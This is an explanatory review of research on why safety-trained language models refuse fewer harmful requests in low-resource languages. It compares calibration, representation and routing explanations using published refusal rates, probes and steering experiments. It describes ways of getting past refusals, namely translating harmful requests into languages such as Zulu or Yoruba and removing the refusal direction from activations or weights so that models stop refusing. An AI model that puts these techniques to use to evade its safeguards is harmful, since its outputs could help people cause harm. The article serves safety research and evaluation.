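# Why aligned language models refuse less in some languages: miscalibrated refusal or weak recognition of harm

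## How do refusals fail when a harmful request is translated?

Developers train large language models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with building a weapon. Models that refuse a harmful request in English often answer it when it is translated into Swahili, Amharic or Yoruba. Researchers have known about this gap since 2023 but still disagree about its cause. One explanation is that the model detects the harm in every language, but in some languages the signal is too weak to trigger a refusal. Another is that the model does not distinguish harmful from harmless requests well in those languages.

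Models learn to refuse in the later stages of training. In pre-training, a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection, much of it web pages in many languages, and picks up dangerous knowledge along with grammar and facts. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on smaller, chosen data. In supervised fine-tuning, they give it example requests paired with good responses, including refusals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the language model learns to write responses that the second model scores highly.

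Most of this later work has centred on English. According to *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), safety fine-tuning therefore does not properly regulate the abilities that models gain in other languages during pre-training. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), which tests open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) in Somali, cites a 2025 survey that still found safety research strongly centred on English.

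A low-resource language is one with little text in the training data. Developers seldom publish the mix of languages they train on, so researchers often use a language's share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, instead. Deng and colleagues classed a language as high-resource if it made up more than 1% of the archive, medium-resource if it made up between 0.1% and 1%, and low-resource if it made up less than 0.1%. This classification depends on the amount of text, not the number of speakers, so Bengali is low-resource despite having about 285 million native speakers.

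### The first studies, 2023 and 2024

Two groups documented the problem in October 2023. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) used Google Translate to translate 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a widely used English test set, into twelve languages. They submitted the translations to OpenAI's GPT-4, translated the responses back into English and had people label each response as engaging with the request, refusing it or unclear. GPT-4 engaged with just under 1% of the requests in English, compared with 53% in Zulu, 43% in Scots Gaelic, 29% in Hmong and 16% in Guarani. Translation alone was enough to produce these increases, since the requests contained none of the trick wording people normally use to get around a model's safeguards (to "jailbreak" it).

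The study's best-known figure, 79%, is the share of harmful requests that got an answer in at least one of four low-resource languages. This is a suitable measure for an attacker who can try all four, but it overstates the failure rate in any single language. Counted the same way, the rate was 22% for the four mid-resource languages and 11% for the four high-resource ones.

When a model refuses less often, only some of the responses that replace refusals are usable harmful answers. GPT-4 refused fewer than 5% of the Hmong requests, but two thirds of its responses were unclear. With the harder languages, it often named the language or translated the request into English instead of answering.

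Deng and colleagues first ran a pilot with 15 requests in 30 languages. ChatGPT gave unsafe responses to about 11% of requests in high-resource languages and 55% in low-resource ones. For the main study, native speakers translated 315 requests into nine languages, which rules out poor machine translation as the cause. The rates were lower than in the pilot but were still higher in languages with fewer resources. ChatGPT gave unsafe responses to 0.63% of requests in English, 4.3% in high-resource languages, 11.3% in medium-resource ones and 14.9% in low-resource ones. For GPT-4, the rates were 0.95%, 3.6%, 4.1% and 10.2%.

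The Bengali results suggest that much of the gap between 10% and the 53% for Zulu comes from which languages each group chose to call low-resource. Zulu and Scots Gaelic were harder for GPT-4 than Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. Both groups tested Bengali on the same June 2023 version of GPT-4 and got similar results. Yong and colleagues, who classed it as mid-resource, measured 13.3%, and Deng and colleagues, who classed it as low-resource, measured 12.7%. The requests and translations differed, so the match may be partly luck.

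The obvious remedy is to do the safety training in more languages. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Language Barrier*. They first confirmed the gap in GPT-4. Excluding irrelevant responses, 25% to 38% of its responses were harmful in each low-resource language, compared with 0% to 2% in each high-resource one. Including irrelevant responses in the total lowers the Igbo rate from 38% to about 27%. The researchers then took the 7-billion-parameter base version of Meta's Llama 2, which had no safety training, and trained it on preference data about safe and helpful responses, which they had translated into both high- and low-resource languages.

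Before this training, the base model had similar harmful rates in high-resource languages (77.4%) and low-resource ones (80.4%). Supervised fine-tuning lowered the rate to 57.4% in high-resource languages but only to 70.6% in low-resource ones. With RLHF, the rates were 66.0% and 78.0%. Meta's own chat version of the model, which was trained far more extensively, had rates of 35.6% and 57.0%. The gap between languages was therefore small at the start and widened during alignment, because the training worked better in high-resource languages than in low-resource ones, even when the data covered both.

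Shen and colleagues concluded that pre-training is the bottleneck, because a model pre-trained on little Hausa or Igbo text learns little from safety training in those languages. That is plausible, but they translated the safety training data by machine, and bad translations could account for some of the shortfall. It is also impossible to tell from response rates alone what goes wrong inside a model.

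### The size of the gap in 2026

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) report the most detailed recent measurements in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*. They tested three open-weight models in 23 languages: Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Google's Gemma-2-9B-it and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. All three models date from 2024 and are small by current standards. The languages are grouped into tiers using the same Common Crawl cut-offs as in 2023. Ten are high-resource, including English, German, Russian, Chinese and Japanese. Seven are medium-resource (Arabic, Korean, Thai, Greek, Hebrew, Hindi and Persian) and six are low-resource (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba).

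For each language, the test set has 572 harmful and 500 harmless requests, nearly all of them machine translations of the same English originals. The harmful refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, and the harmless refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that it refuses. A model's selectivity is its harmful refusal rate minus its harmless refusal rate. Both rates are needed because a model that didn't understand Khmer at all might refuse everything or nothing, which only a comparison of the two would reveal. Another language model judged which responses were refusals, and it tended to overcount them somewhat.

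| Harmful / harmless refusal rate (%) | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6 / 0.9 | 74.4 / 2.5 | 28.8 / 13.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5 / 0.6 | 69.8 / 1.1 | 32.5 / 5.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.5 / 1.7 | 92.5 / 1.6 | 70.3 / 10.1 |
| Average | 87.9 / 1.1 | 78.9 / 1.7 | 43.9 / 9.8 |

On average, the refusal rate for harmful requests falls by half between the high-resource and the low-resource tier, with most of the fall in the last step. The rate for harmless requests rises from about 1% to 9.8%, so selectivity, the gap between the two rates, drops from roughly 87 points to 34. The models still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones in low-resource languages, but they make both kinds of error more often. Yoruba accounts for a good part of the refusals of harmless requests. Without it, the low-resource average for harmless requests is 6.5%,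 while the average for harmful requests stays at 43.9%.

The averages hide large differences between models. Gemma refuses 86.2% of harmful requests in Swahili and 1.0% of harmless ones, which is close to its behaviour in English. Qwen refuses 22.9% of the same harmful requests. In Amharic, Qwen refuses 4.4% of harmful requests and 5.4% of harmless ones, so its refusals there don't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. In Yoruba it refuses 43.5% of harmful requests, its highest rate in any of the six low-resource languages, but it also refuses 39.8% of harmless ones, so the high rate is almost no evidence that it recognises harm.

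The order of the languages also varies between models. Swahili is Gemma's best low-resource language and Qwen's second worst. Llama refuses only 57.0% of harmful requests in Japanese, a high-resource language, and 50.5% in Korean. A language's share of the web predicts the broad trend, but much depends on what each developer put into the training, which outsiders mostly cannot see.

A second benchmark, *LSR* (2026), also finds lower refusal rates outside English, in a partly different set of languages. Given matched harmful requests, models refuse about 90% in English but between 35% and 55% in four West African languages.

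It is harder to establish whether the gap persists in the leading closed models, which are available only through their developers' services. Anthropic published results by language for Claude Opus 4.6 in its February 2026 system card, the safety report that accompanies a release. The model gave harmless responses, which include safe redirections as well as refusals, to a smaller share of harmful requests in English (99.11%) than in Arabic, Chinese, French, Korean, Russian and Hindi (99.61% to 99.87%). It refused slightly more benign requests on sensitive topics in Arabic and Hindi (just over 1%) than in English (0.37%).

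The old pattern has disappeared in these languages, at least in this model and on these requests. Three of the seven, Arabic, Korean and Hindi, belong to the medium-resource tier, where Qwen and Llama already do noticeably worse, but none belongs to the low-resource tier, where the open models fail most. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers the same seven languages and reports only pooled results. The rate of harmless responses was 94.67% through the programming interface without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer puts before a conversation) and 99.53% on the claude.ai website, which uses one. Pooling could hide a weak result in one language. Anthropic's results also don't show how its models behave in Amharic or Yoruba, or how other companies' closed models behave.

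### Looking inside the model

To find out why refusals fail, researchers examine the activations a model computes as it produces a response. This requires access to the model's parameters, so nearly all of the work uses open-weight models.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, a transformer (the network design of almost all current language models) keeps a list of a few thousand numbers, called the residual stream. The list passes through a few dozen layers, and each layer computes an update from the list and adds it. The state of the list at a particular layer and token is called an activation, written *h* below. We can think of *h* as a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the list.

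Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in that space, and there is a simple recipe for finding one. Run the model on a set of harmful requests and on a set of harmless ones, and record *h* each time at the same layer and the same token position. Let *a* be the average activation for the harmful requests and *b* the average for the harmless ones. The harmfulness direction is the difference between the two averages, scaled to length one:

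*v* = (*a* − *b*) / ‖*a* − *b*‖

It points from the harmless cluster towards the harmful one. Any new request, in any language, then gets a harmfulness score, the projection of its activation on this direction:

*s* = *h* · *v*

The dot stands for multiplying the two lists entry by entry and summing the results. A high score means the activation lies far towards the harmful side.

A score is only a measurement, and a direction could track harmfulness without having any influence on what the model does. To test for influence, researchers change the activation while the model is running, a technique known as steering. They can add some multiple λ of the direction, or remove the direction altogether:

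adding: *h* → *h* + λ*v*

removing: *h* → *h* − (*h* · *v*)*v*

Because *v* has length one, adding λ*v* raises the score by λ, and removing the component along *v* sets the score to zero. Neither change affects the part of *h* perpendicular to *v*. For example, if a request scores 5, adding 2*v* raises the score to 7, and removal lowers it to 0. If refusals then appear or disappear, the direction has a causal effect on refusal at that point in the network.

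Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, showed how strong that effect can be. They studied 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed the difference between average activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, at every layer and at several token positions after the instruction. From these candidate directions, they used separate validation data to choose the one that best suppressed refusal when removed and caused refusal when added, while otherwise changing the model little. When they removed the chosen direction at all layers and tokens, the models stopped refusing most of 100 new harmful instructions. When they added it at a single layer, the models refused ordinary harmless instructions, including one about the health benefits of yoga.

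The researchers also made the removal permanent by editing the parameters so that no part of the model can write along the direction. On a standard set of 159 harmful requests, this edit raised the share that Qwen 7B answered from 7% to 79%. For Llama 2 7B, the share rose from 0% to 23% with the model's default system prompt, and the edited model answered 80% without that prompt. One direction thus accounts for much of the refusal behaviour, though the system prompt can still have a large effect.

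A direction with this much influence over refusal is a refusal direction, but the method for finding it compares harmful requests with harmless ones. In English, a well-trained model refuses most harmful requests and few harmless ones, so the comparison mixes the model's recognition of harm with its preparation to refuse. Aziz and colleagues use the same method but call the result a harmfulness direction, and they take it from the layer where removing it reduces refusal most. The word "single" also needs qualification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) compares 11 sets of refusals, some made on safety grounds and others because a request is unclear or beyond the model's abilities, and finds that their directions are geometrically distinct. Steering along any of them still has much the same effect, increasing refusals of every sort, including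 unwarranted ones.

A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations to test what can be read from them. A harmfulness score with a cut-off is about the simplest probe, and more flexible ones learn their own weighting of the numbers in *h*. Researchers use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), often shortened to AUC, to measure how well a probe separates harmful from harmless requests without choosing a cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect separation. Suppose two harmful requests score 3 and 4, and two harmless ones score 1 and 3.5. The harmful request scores higher in three of the four possible pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. Subtracting 2 from all four scores would leave the AUROC unchanged, because it depends only on their order, but a model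 that refuses at a score of 3 or more would then refuse neither harmful request.

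## What does each explanation claim, and what does it predict?

Several things have to go right before a model refuses a request, and each explanation of the language gap puts the fault at a different point. In simplified form, there are five steps:

1. The model understands what the request is asking for.
2. It registers the harm, meaning that its activations differ from those for harmless requests.
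3. It passes this information on to the refusal direction.
4. The signal on that direction crosses the refusal threshold, the level above which the model refuses.
5. The model writes a refusal.

A *representation failure* is a fault at step 1 or 2, where the internal state no longer separates harmful from harmless requests well. The model may not process the Amharic sentence correctly, or it may process the words without connecting them to danger. A *routing failure* is a fault at step 3, where the information about harm is present but does not reach the direction that triggers refusal. A *calibration failure* is a fault at step 4, where harmful requests still score above harmless ones but too low to cross the refusal threshold. Step 5 can also fail, for example when a model writes a garbled refusal that the judge doesn't recognise, but that is a measurement problem and doesn't explain the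 gap.

Step 3 is on the list because of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025). The paper found that activations at the last token of the user's instruction cluster by whether the request is harmful, while activations at the end of the prompt, a few tokens later, cluster by whether the model refuses. A model can therefore represent a request as harmful and still answer it.

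Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, write step 4 as a rule. The model refuses when

*h* · *r* > τ

where *h* is the activation, *r* the refusal direction and τ the threshold. Real models are probably less sharp than this, with refusal becoming gradually more likely as the score rises, but the rule is good enough for working out what each explanation implies.

### Other meanings of "calibration" and "threshold"

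In machine learning, calibration usually means that a model's confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) uses the word this way for guard models, separate classifiers that screen requests or responses. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) also uses it this way, for models that answer questions in English and 16 African languages and state their confidence. Calibration in this sense can be worse in low-resource languages. For one model in *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025), the average gap between confidence and accuracy on exam questions is about 17 percentage points in high-resource languages and 27 in low-resource ones. This difference on exam questions doesn't show that the model's harm signal falls short of its refusal threshold.

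"Threshold" also has two meanings. One is the model's own refusal threshold, which training produces indirectly and researchers have to infer from behaviour or activations. The other is the threshold of a guard model or probe, which a developer can set directly. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) warns that systems with thresholds validated only in English make markedly less reliable decisions for speakers of lower-resource languages.

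*Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (2026), a Bengali benchmark, gives an example of such an outside threshold. Meta's guard model Llama Guard 4 flagged 15.4% of the material as unsafe, close to the 15.8% that the study's own judge rated as fully harmful. The share flagged by a second guard model was closer to the share that counted as harmful under a broader definition, which included partly harmful material. The study attributes the disagreement to mismatched thresholds. However, Llama Guard 4 agreed with the study's judge no more often than chance. Two classifiers that differed only in their thresholds would normally agree more often than that, so Llama Guard 4 probably also does badly at ranking Bengali material by harmfulness.

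The distinction affects how to interpret the main evidence for miscalibrated refusal. Aziz and colleagues add a small classifier that reads the model's activations, set its cut-off using a few examples in the target language, and use it to decide when to steer the model towards refusal. If this works, it shows that the activations contain enough information to sort the requests in the test, but not that a misplaced refusal threshold was the only thing wrong with the model.

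### A worked example

Suppose that harmfulness scores follow normal distributions and that a model refuses every request scoring above 2. In English, harmful requests average 4 and harmless ones 0, each with a standard deviation of 1. The threshold is two standard deviations from each average, so the model refuses 97.7% of harmful requests and 2.3% of harmless ones.

Suppose the threshold is still 2 in two low-resource languages. In Language A, harmful requests average 1.6 and harmless ones 0, with a spread of 0.4. In Language B, harmful requests average 1 and harmless ones 0, with a spread of 1. In both languages, the threshold is one spread above the average for harmful requests, so the model refuses 15.9% of them. A study that measured only how often the model refuses harmful requests would find the two languages equally unsafe.

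The AUROC tells them apart. Take one harmful and one harmless request at random. The difference between their scores also follows a normal distribution, with a mean equal to the gap between the two averages and a spread √2 times that of a single score. The AUROC is the chance that this difference is positive:

AUROC = Φ((μ₁ − μ₀) / (σ√2))

Here μ₁ and μ₀ are the harmful and harmless averages, σ is the spread, and Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *x*. For Language A the fraction is 1.6 / 0.566 = 2.83, the same as for English, and the AUROC is 0.998. For Language B the fraction is 1 / 1.414 = 0.71, and the AUROC is 0.76.

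This difference determines what a new threshold can achieve. When the two spreads are equal, selectivity is highest with the threshold midway between the two averages. Moving the threshold there in Language A, from 2 to 0.8, restores the English rates exactly. In Language B, moving it to 0.5 raises the refusal rate for harmful requests to 69.1%, but the model then also refuses 30.9% of harmless requests.

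| | Averages (harmful, harmless) | Spread | AUROC | Refused at threshold 2 (harmful / harmless) | Refused at midpoint (harmful / harmless) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4, 0 | 1 | 0.998 | 97.7% / 2.3% | 97.7% / 2.3% |
| Language A | 1.6, 0 | 0.4 | 0.998 | 15.9% / under 0.1% | 97.7% / 2.3% |
| Language B | 1, 0 | 1 | 0.76 | 15.9% / 2.3% | 69.1% / 30.9% |
| Language C | 1, −3 | 1 | 0.998 | 15.9% / under 0.1% | 97.7% / 2.3% |

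In Language A, every score is 40% of its English value. Language C shows another kind of calibration failure, a uniform shift in which every score is 3 points lower than in English. The AUROC stays at 0.998 because the shift doesn't change the order of the scores. Adding a fixed amount to every score has the same effect as lowering the threshold by that amount, so steering can substitute for changing the threshold.

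The example also connects the two senses of calibration. If someone uses the English distributions to convert scores into probabilities of harm, assuming equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, an average harmful request in Language A, which scores 1.6, gets a probability of 17%. Under Language A's own distributions, the probability is above 99.9%, so a calibration failure can look like underconfidence. Correcting the confidence doesn't fix a representation failure, however. In Language B, even a perfectly calibrated conversion gives the average harmful request a probability of only 62%, because the scores don't contain enough information to support a higher one.

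### Separation and threshold in observed refusals

Signal detection theory offers a way to estimate both quantities from refusal rates alone. It describes an observer who reports a signal whenever the evidence passes a threshold. With *H* for the harmful refusal rate, *F* for the harmless refusal rate and *z* for the inverse of Φ, the two measures, as set out in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), are

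*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The sensitivity *d′* is the distance between the two averages, measured in spreads. The criterion *c* is how far the threshold lies above their midpoint. In the example, English has a *d′* of 4 and a *c* of 0, Language A has 4 and 3, and Language B has 1 and 1.5. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) calls *c* the refusal threshold. But *c* is measured relative to the midpoint, so it rises if the threshold goes up or if the scores go down, and we cannot tell which happened from behaviour alone.

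The two measures can change separately in real models. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 models the same requests under eight kinds of system prompt. Models were readier to refuse when prompts stressed refusing, with an average *c* of 0.30, compared with 0.55 when prompts stressed answering. Every model shifted in this direction. The effect on *d′*, which measures how well models tell which requests to refuse, was smaller and less consistent. The experiment varied prompts, not languages, so it shows only that this kind of shift is possible.

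Applying the same formulas to the refusal rates reported by Aziz and colleagues gives Gemma a *d′* of 4.1 in English, 3.4 in Swahili and 1.9 in Burmese. For Qwen, *d′* is 3.9 in English, 0.6 in Swahili and roughly zero in Amharic. These estimates are rough because they assume equal spreads and the English values are based on a handful of refused harmless requests. Still, drops this large are hard to explain by calibration failure alone, which should leave *d′* unchanged.

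The refusal rates for harmless requests support the same conclusion. In Languages A and C, the model refuses almost no harmless requests, because their scores have either moved further from the threshold or stayed where they were with less spread. In the three real models, however, harmless refusals become more common in low-resource languages, which a pure calibration failure would not cause. Some of these refusals may be judging errors or replies from a model that did not understand the request.

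Even so, a low *d′* in behaviour does not prove a representation failure, because the signal can also degrade after the model has registered the harm. Suppose a model registers harm in some language as clearly as in English, with average scores of 4 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones, and a spread of 1. If exactly 40% of each score reaches the refusal direction, the averages there are 1.6 and 0 with a spread of 0.4, as in Language A. If 25% reaches it, and unrelated variation keeps the spread at 1, the averages are 1 and 0, as in Language B. A routing failure can therefore produce the same results as either rival explanation when researchers look only at the refusal direction or at behaviour. To detect it, they also need to measure the signal at the point where the model registers harm.

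### Why the explanations can hold together

Language B's scores separate the requests poorly, and the threshold is too high for them. Selectivity is 13.6 points at the old threshold and 38.3 at the midpoint, compared with 95.4 in English, so a better threshold recovers about 25 of the 82 lost points. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (Balani and Panda, 2026) makes the corresponding point about real models, that a weak representation can still support a useful threshold. Improvement after recalibration therefore does not prove that the representation is intact.

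The mix of the two causes can also differ between languages within one model. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) tested a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model answered about a quarter of harmful requests in Belarusian, where harmful and harmless activations were moderately well separated, and around nine in ten in Bashkir and Tajik, where they were barely separated. Belarusian is close to Russian, which probably helps. The mix also differs between models, as the Swahili figures for Gemma and Qwen show. Whether the gap is a matter of calibration or representation may therefore depend on the model and the language.

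### Who holds which view

Verma and Bharadwaj (2025), in *The Hidden Space of Safety*, stress weak separation between toxic and non-toxic text in a model's activations. They compared the final-layer activations of seven models before and after alignment, the later training that makes a model follow instructions and refuse. They used 2,500 toxic and 2,500 non-toxic sentences in each of four languages (English, Hindi, Chinese and German). They then reduced the activations to their ten main dimensions of variation and measured the distance between the toxic and non-toxic clusters.

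One of their measures is the Bhattacharyya distance, which is zero when two distributions coincide and grows as they overlap less. For two normal distributions with equal spread, it equals *d′*² / 8, so in the worked example it would be 2 for English and 0.125 for Language B. The table shows the distances before and after alignment for the five general-purpose models available in both versions.

| Bhattacharyya distance, before → after | English | Hindi | German | Chinese |
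|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.04 → 2.59 | 0.18 → 0.67 | 0.19 → 0.39 | 0.00 → 0.10 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.30 → 0.84 | 0.03 → 0.17 | 0.08 → 0.08 | 0.02 → 0.02 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.11 → 0.96 | 0.54 → 0.37 | 0.13 → 0.21 | 0.00 → 0.02 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.17 → 0.60 | 0.51 → 0.15 | 0.05 → 0.20 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.21 → 1.16 | 1.24 → 0.39 | 0.11 → 0.23 | 0.00 → 0.07 |

Alignment increased the separation in English in every model. In Hindi, it reduced the separation in Llama 3.1 and both Gemma models, all of which had separated Hindi better than English before alignment. A harder test paired each toxic sentence with a lightly edited harmless version, often differing by only a word or two. English sentences were still meaningfully separated in this test, but Hindi ones showed no clear separation before or after alignment.

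The study's strength is its before-and-after comparison, in which the sentences stay the same and only the model changes. Comparisons between languages are less reliable. Separation in Chinese is close to zero, far below Hindi, yet Aziz and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 refuses more harmful requests in Chinese (82.0%) than in Hindi (67.0%), and that Gemma 2 refuses about 92% in both. Separation therefore does not predict refusal well. The test sentences were toxic text, not requests for help with something harmful, and the toxicity data may differ in kind between languages. Final-layer activations may also reflect the model's preparation to refuse, so some of the increase in English could come from steps after the model registers harm. None of the four languages is low-resource, a limitation the researchers acknowledge.

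Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, also blame weak separation between harmful and harmless requests. In their account, languages share a refusal direction, but the two kinds of request are less distinct along it outside English. They describe their analysis as "downstream" of the step at which the model identifies harm, so it does not show where the separation was lost.

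Aziz and colleagues answer both groups, arguing that harmful requests in low-resource languages still score above harmless ones but that the scores have shifted downwards. They call this an "action failure", a term that covers both calibration and routing, and accept that the scores may not separate harmful from harmless requests well enough in some languages. Balani and Panda reply that the ranking looks good only because the harmless test requests were so unlike the harmful ones, and that testing with more similar requests shows the representation itself is degraded. Ifebi and colleagues hold that harm is represented but scores below the threshold in the middle tiers, and that its representation breaks down in some of the lowest-resource languages.

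### What each explanation predicts

Two kinds of probe can help test these views. A *transfer probe* is trained on data in English or another high-resource language and tested on a different language, while an *in-language probe* is trained and tested on the same language. If the transfer probe fails and the in-language probe succeeds, the information about harm is present but lies along a different direction than in English. A refusal mechanism tuned to English could then miss it, which would be a routing failure. If both probes fail, a representation failure is more likely.

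The choice of harmless requests matters just as much. *Easy negatives* look nothing like harmful requests, so a probe can separate the two by topic or style. *Hard negatives* are harmless requests worded like harmful ones, so separating them takes something closer to recognition of harm. The predictions below assume hard negatives and a model with only one of the two failures. "Recover" means return towards the English rates.

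| Measurement or intervention | Calibration failure | Representation failure | Routing failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-language probe where the model registers harm | High AUROC | Low AUROC | High AUROC |
| Scores on the refusal direction | Harmful requests rank above harmless ones, but score too low | Harmful and harmless scores overlap heavily | Scores overlap, or rank well but are too small |
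| Harmless refusals before any repair | Stay near zero | Stay level or rise | Depend on how much unrelated variation reaches the refusal direction |
| Lowering the threshold for all requests | Harmful refusals recover, with few extra harmless ones | Both kinds of refusal rise together | Harmful refusals recover only if the signal arrives weak but clean |
| Smallest repair that should suffice | Resetting the threshold with a few examples in the language | Better learning of the language and of harm in it | Linking the existing information about harm to refusal |

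## Does one refusal direction control refusal in every language?

A low score on the English refusal direction can explain a missed refusal in Amharic only if that direction also controls refusal in Amharic. If each language has its own refusal direction, the English score doesn't show whether the Amharic signal is weak. Wang and colleagues tested whether refusal directions work across languages by taking them from one language and removing or adding them while models responded to requests in another.

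### Removing and adding the direction in 14 languages

Their dataset, PolyRefuse, starts with the English prompts that Arditi and colleagues used. The harmful requests come from AdvBench and two similar collections, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. Wang and colleagues used Google Translate to translate the prompts into 13 other languages. Only Yoruba is low-resource by the Common Crawl cut-offs. Aziz and colleagues later addressed this shortage of low-resource languages by extending the dataset to 23 languages. To check the translations, Wang and colleagues translated the harmful requests back into English and compared their meaning with the originals. On a similarity scale with a maximum of 100, Dutch scored 91, Thai 82 and Yoruba 72, so the Yoruba requests probably lost more of their meaning than the others.

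The paper tested three models on 572 harmful requests in each language. The responses were translated into English, and WildGuard, an open classifier, judged whether the model had complied. All three models complied most often in Yoruba, where Gemma 2 9B complied with 56.6% of the requests, Qwen2.5 7B with 74.0% and Llama 3.1 8B with 82.9%. In the other languages, Gemma complied with less than 8%, Qwen with between 8.7% (Spanish) and 23.4% (Korean), and Llama with between 1.9% (English) and 29.2% (Korean). The paper calls a language "safety-aligned" when a model reliably refuses harmful requests in it, so the term describes the model's behaviour.

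The researchers extracted a direction from each source language with Arditi and colleagues' method. They left out harmful requests that the model was not inclined to refuse, meaning those with a negative refusal score. The score is log *p* − log(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that the response opens with a typical refusal word, such as "I" in English. It is negative when a refusal opening is less likely than not.

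Removing the English direction raised compliance steeply in all the safety-aligned languages, so refusals in those languages depend on it. Removing the German, Chinese or Thai direction had about as large an effect, with compliance near or above 90% in the other languages.

A control on Llama in English suggests that the effect is specific to the chosen direction. Removing that direction cut refusals from 99% to 2% and barely changed the score on a standard knowledge test (68.5 before, 68.0 after). When the researchers removed each of two other candidate directions instead, the refusal rate was 100% for one and 55% for the other, and the test score dropped to about 66 both times.

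Removing the English refusal direction raised Gemma's compliance in Yoruba from 57% to 87%, and removing the German, Chinese or Thai direction raised it above 90%. Most of Gemma's Yoruba refusals therefore depend on the same direction as its English refusals, which is evidence against a separate Yoruba mechanism. This doesn't prove that the directions are identical, since Ifebi and colleagues cite work in which families of directions can control refusal in a single model. It also doesn't explain why Gemma refuses so seldom in Yoruba, because calibration, representation and routing failures can each leave too little signal along the shared direction.

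Adding the English direction reduced compliance instead. Gemma's compliance fell to 0% in most languages, but in Yoruba only from 58% (56.6% in the paper's baseline table) to 28%. Wang and colleagues comment that refusal is hard to induce in a language that lacks safety alignment.

Weak recognition of harm can't explain that 28% by itself, though. Arditi and colleagues found in English that adding the refusal direction made models refuse even harmless instructions. If the direction is added at a comparable strength, Gemma should refuse a Yoruba request whether or not it recognises the harm. Some requests may start with scores too low for the addition to lift them over the threshold, or the direction may affect Gemma's output less in Yoruba. WildGuard may also have counted some garbled replies as compliance. Success in the other languages is no evidence that Gemma recognises harm in them,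 because adding the direction raises the scores of harmless requests just as much, and the reported rates cover only harmful ones.

### Is weak separation to blame?

After finding a shared mechanism, Wang and colleagues looked for the cause of the failures in the geometry of the activations. They compared directions across languages by cosine similarity, which is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, and found high similarity around the layers from which they had extracted the directions. But when they plotted the activations in two dimensions, harmful and harmless requests formed clearly separate clusters in English and less distinct ones in other languages. The harmful requests that models had answered lay between the clusters. The researchers concluded that the weak separation outside English is "a key factor" in the failures.

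The high similarity is less informative than it looks, because the researchers dropped harmful requests with negative refusal scores before extracting the directions. Each direction therefore reflects the difference between harmless requests and the harmful requests that the model already tended to refuse. The directions may be parallel partly because this selection kept the cases where the refusal mechanism worked. The many harmful Yoruba requests that the models answered probably contributed little to the directions.

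The position of the answered requests fits a calibration failure at least as well as a representation failure. Requests that score above the harmless ones but below the threshold would lie between the clusters, whereas requests the model mistook for harmless would lie among the harmless ones. The researchers also subtracted the average activation for refused harmful requests from the average for answered ones. Subtracting this difference from the activations for answered requests made the models refuse at least 75% of them in each of six languages, and adding it to the activations for refused requests made the models answer between 20% and 100%. A threshold would produce this kind of switch, but Yoruba was not among the six languages.

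To measure separation, Wang and colleagues used the silhouette score. For each request, let *d*₁ be its average distance from requests of the same kind (harmful or harmless) and *d*₂ its average distance from requests of the other kind. The silhouette of the request is

*s* = (*d*₂ − *d*₁) / max(*d*₁, *d*₂)

and the score for a language is the average over all requests. A request that is on average 6 units from its own kind and 10 from the other kind gets 0.4. A score near 1 means tight clusters far apart, and a score near 0 means that the clusters overlap. The table sets the scores beside the compliance rates from the same paper.

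| Silhouette score / compliance with harmful requests | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.50 / 1.9% | 0.39 / 9.6% | 0.31 / 0.4% |
| German | 0.22 / 3.5% | 0.24 / 13.5% | 0.29 / 1.4% |
| Chinese | 0.23 / 11.9% | 0.20 / 14.9% | 0.28 / 3.1% |
| Thai | 0.24 / 10.0% | 0.21 / 21.0% | 0.28 / 4.5% |
| Yoruba | 0.32 / 82.9% | 0.29 / 74.0% | 0.23 / 56.6% |

If weak separation causes the failures, compliance should rise as the silhouette score falls. This holds in Gemma, where each row of the table has a lower score (before rounding) and higher compliance than the row above it. It doesn't hold in Llama or Qwen. Llama separates Yoruba better than German (0.32 against 0.22), yet complies with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German. The same reversal occurs in Qwen. English has the best separation and the lowest compliance of these five languages in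 all three models, so separation may still play a part. But weak separation, as measured by the silhouette score, can't explain the largest failure in Llama or Qwen.

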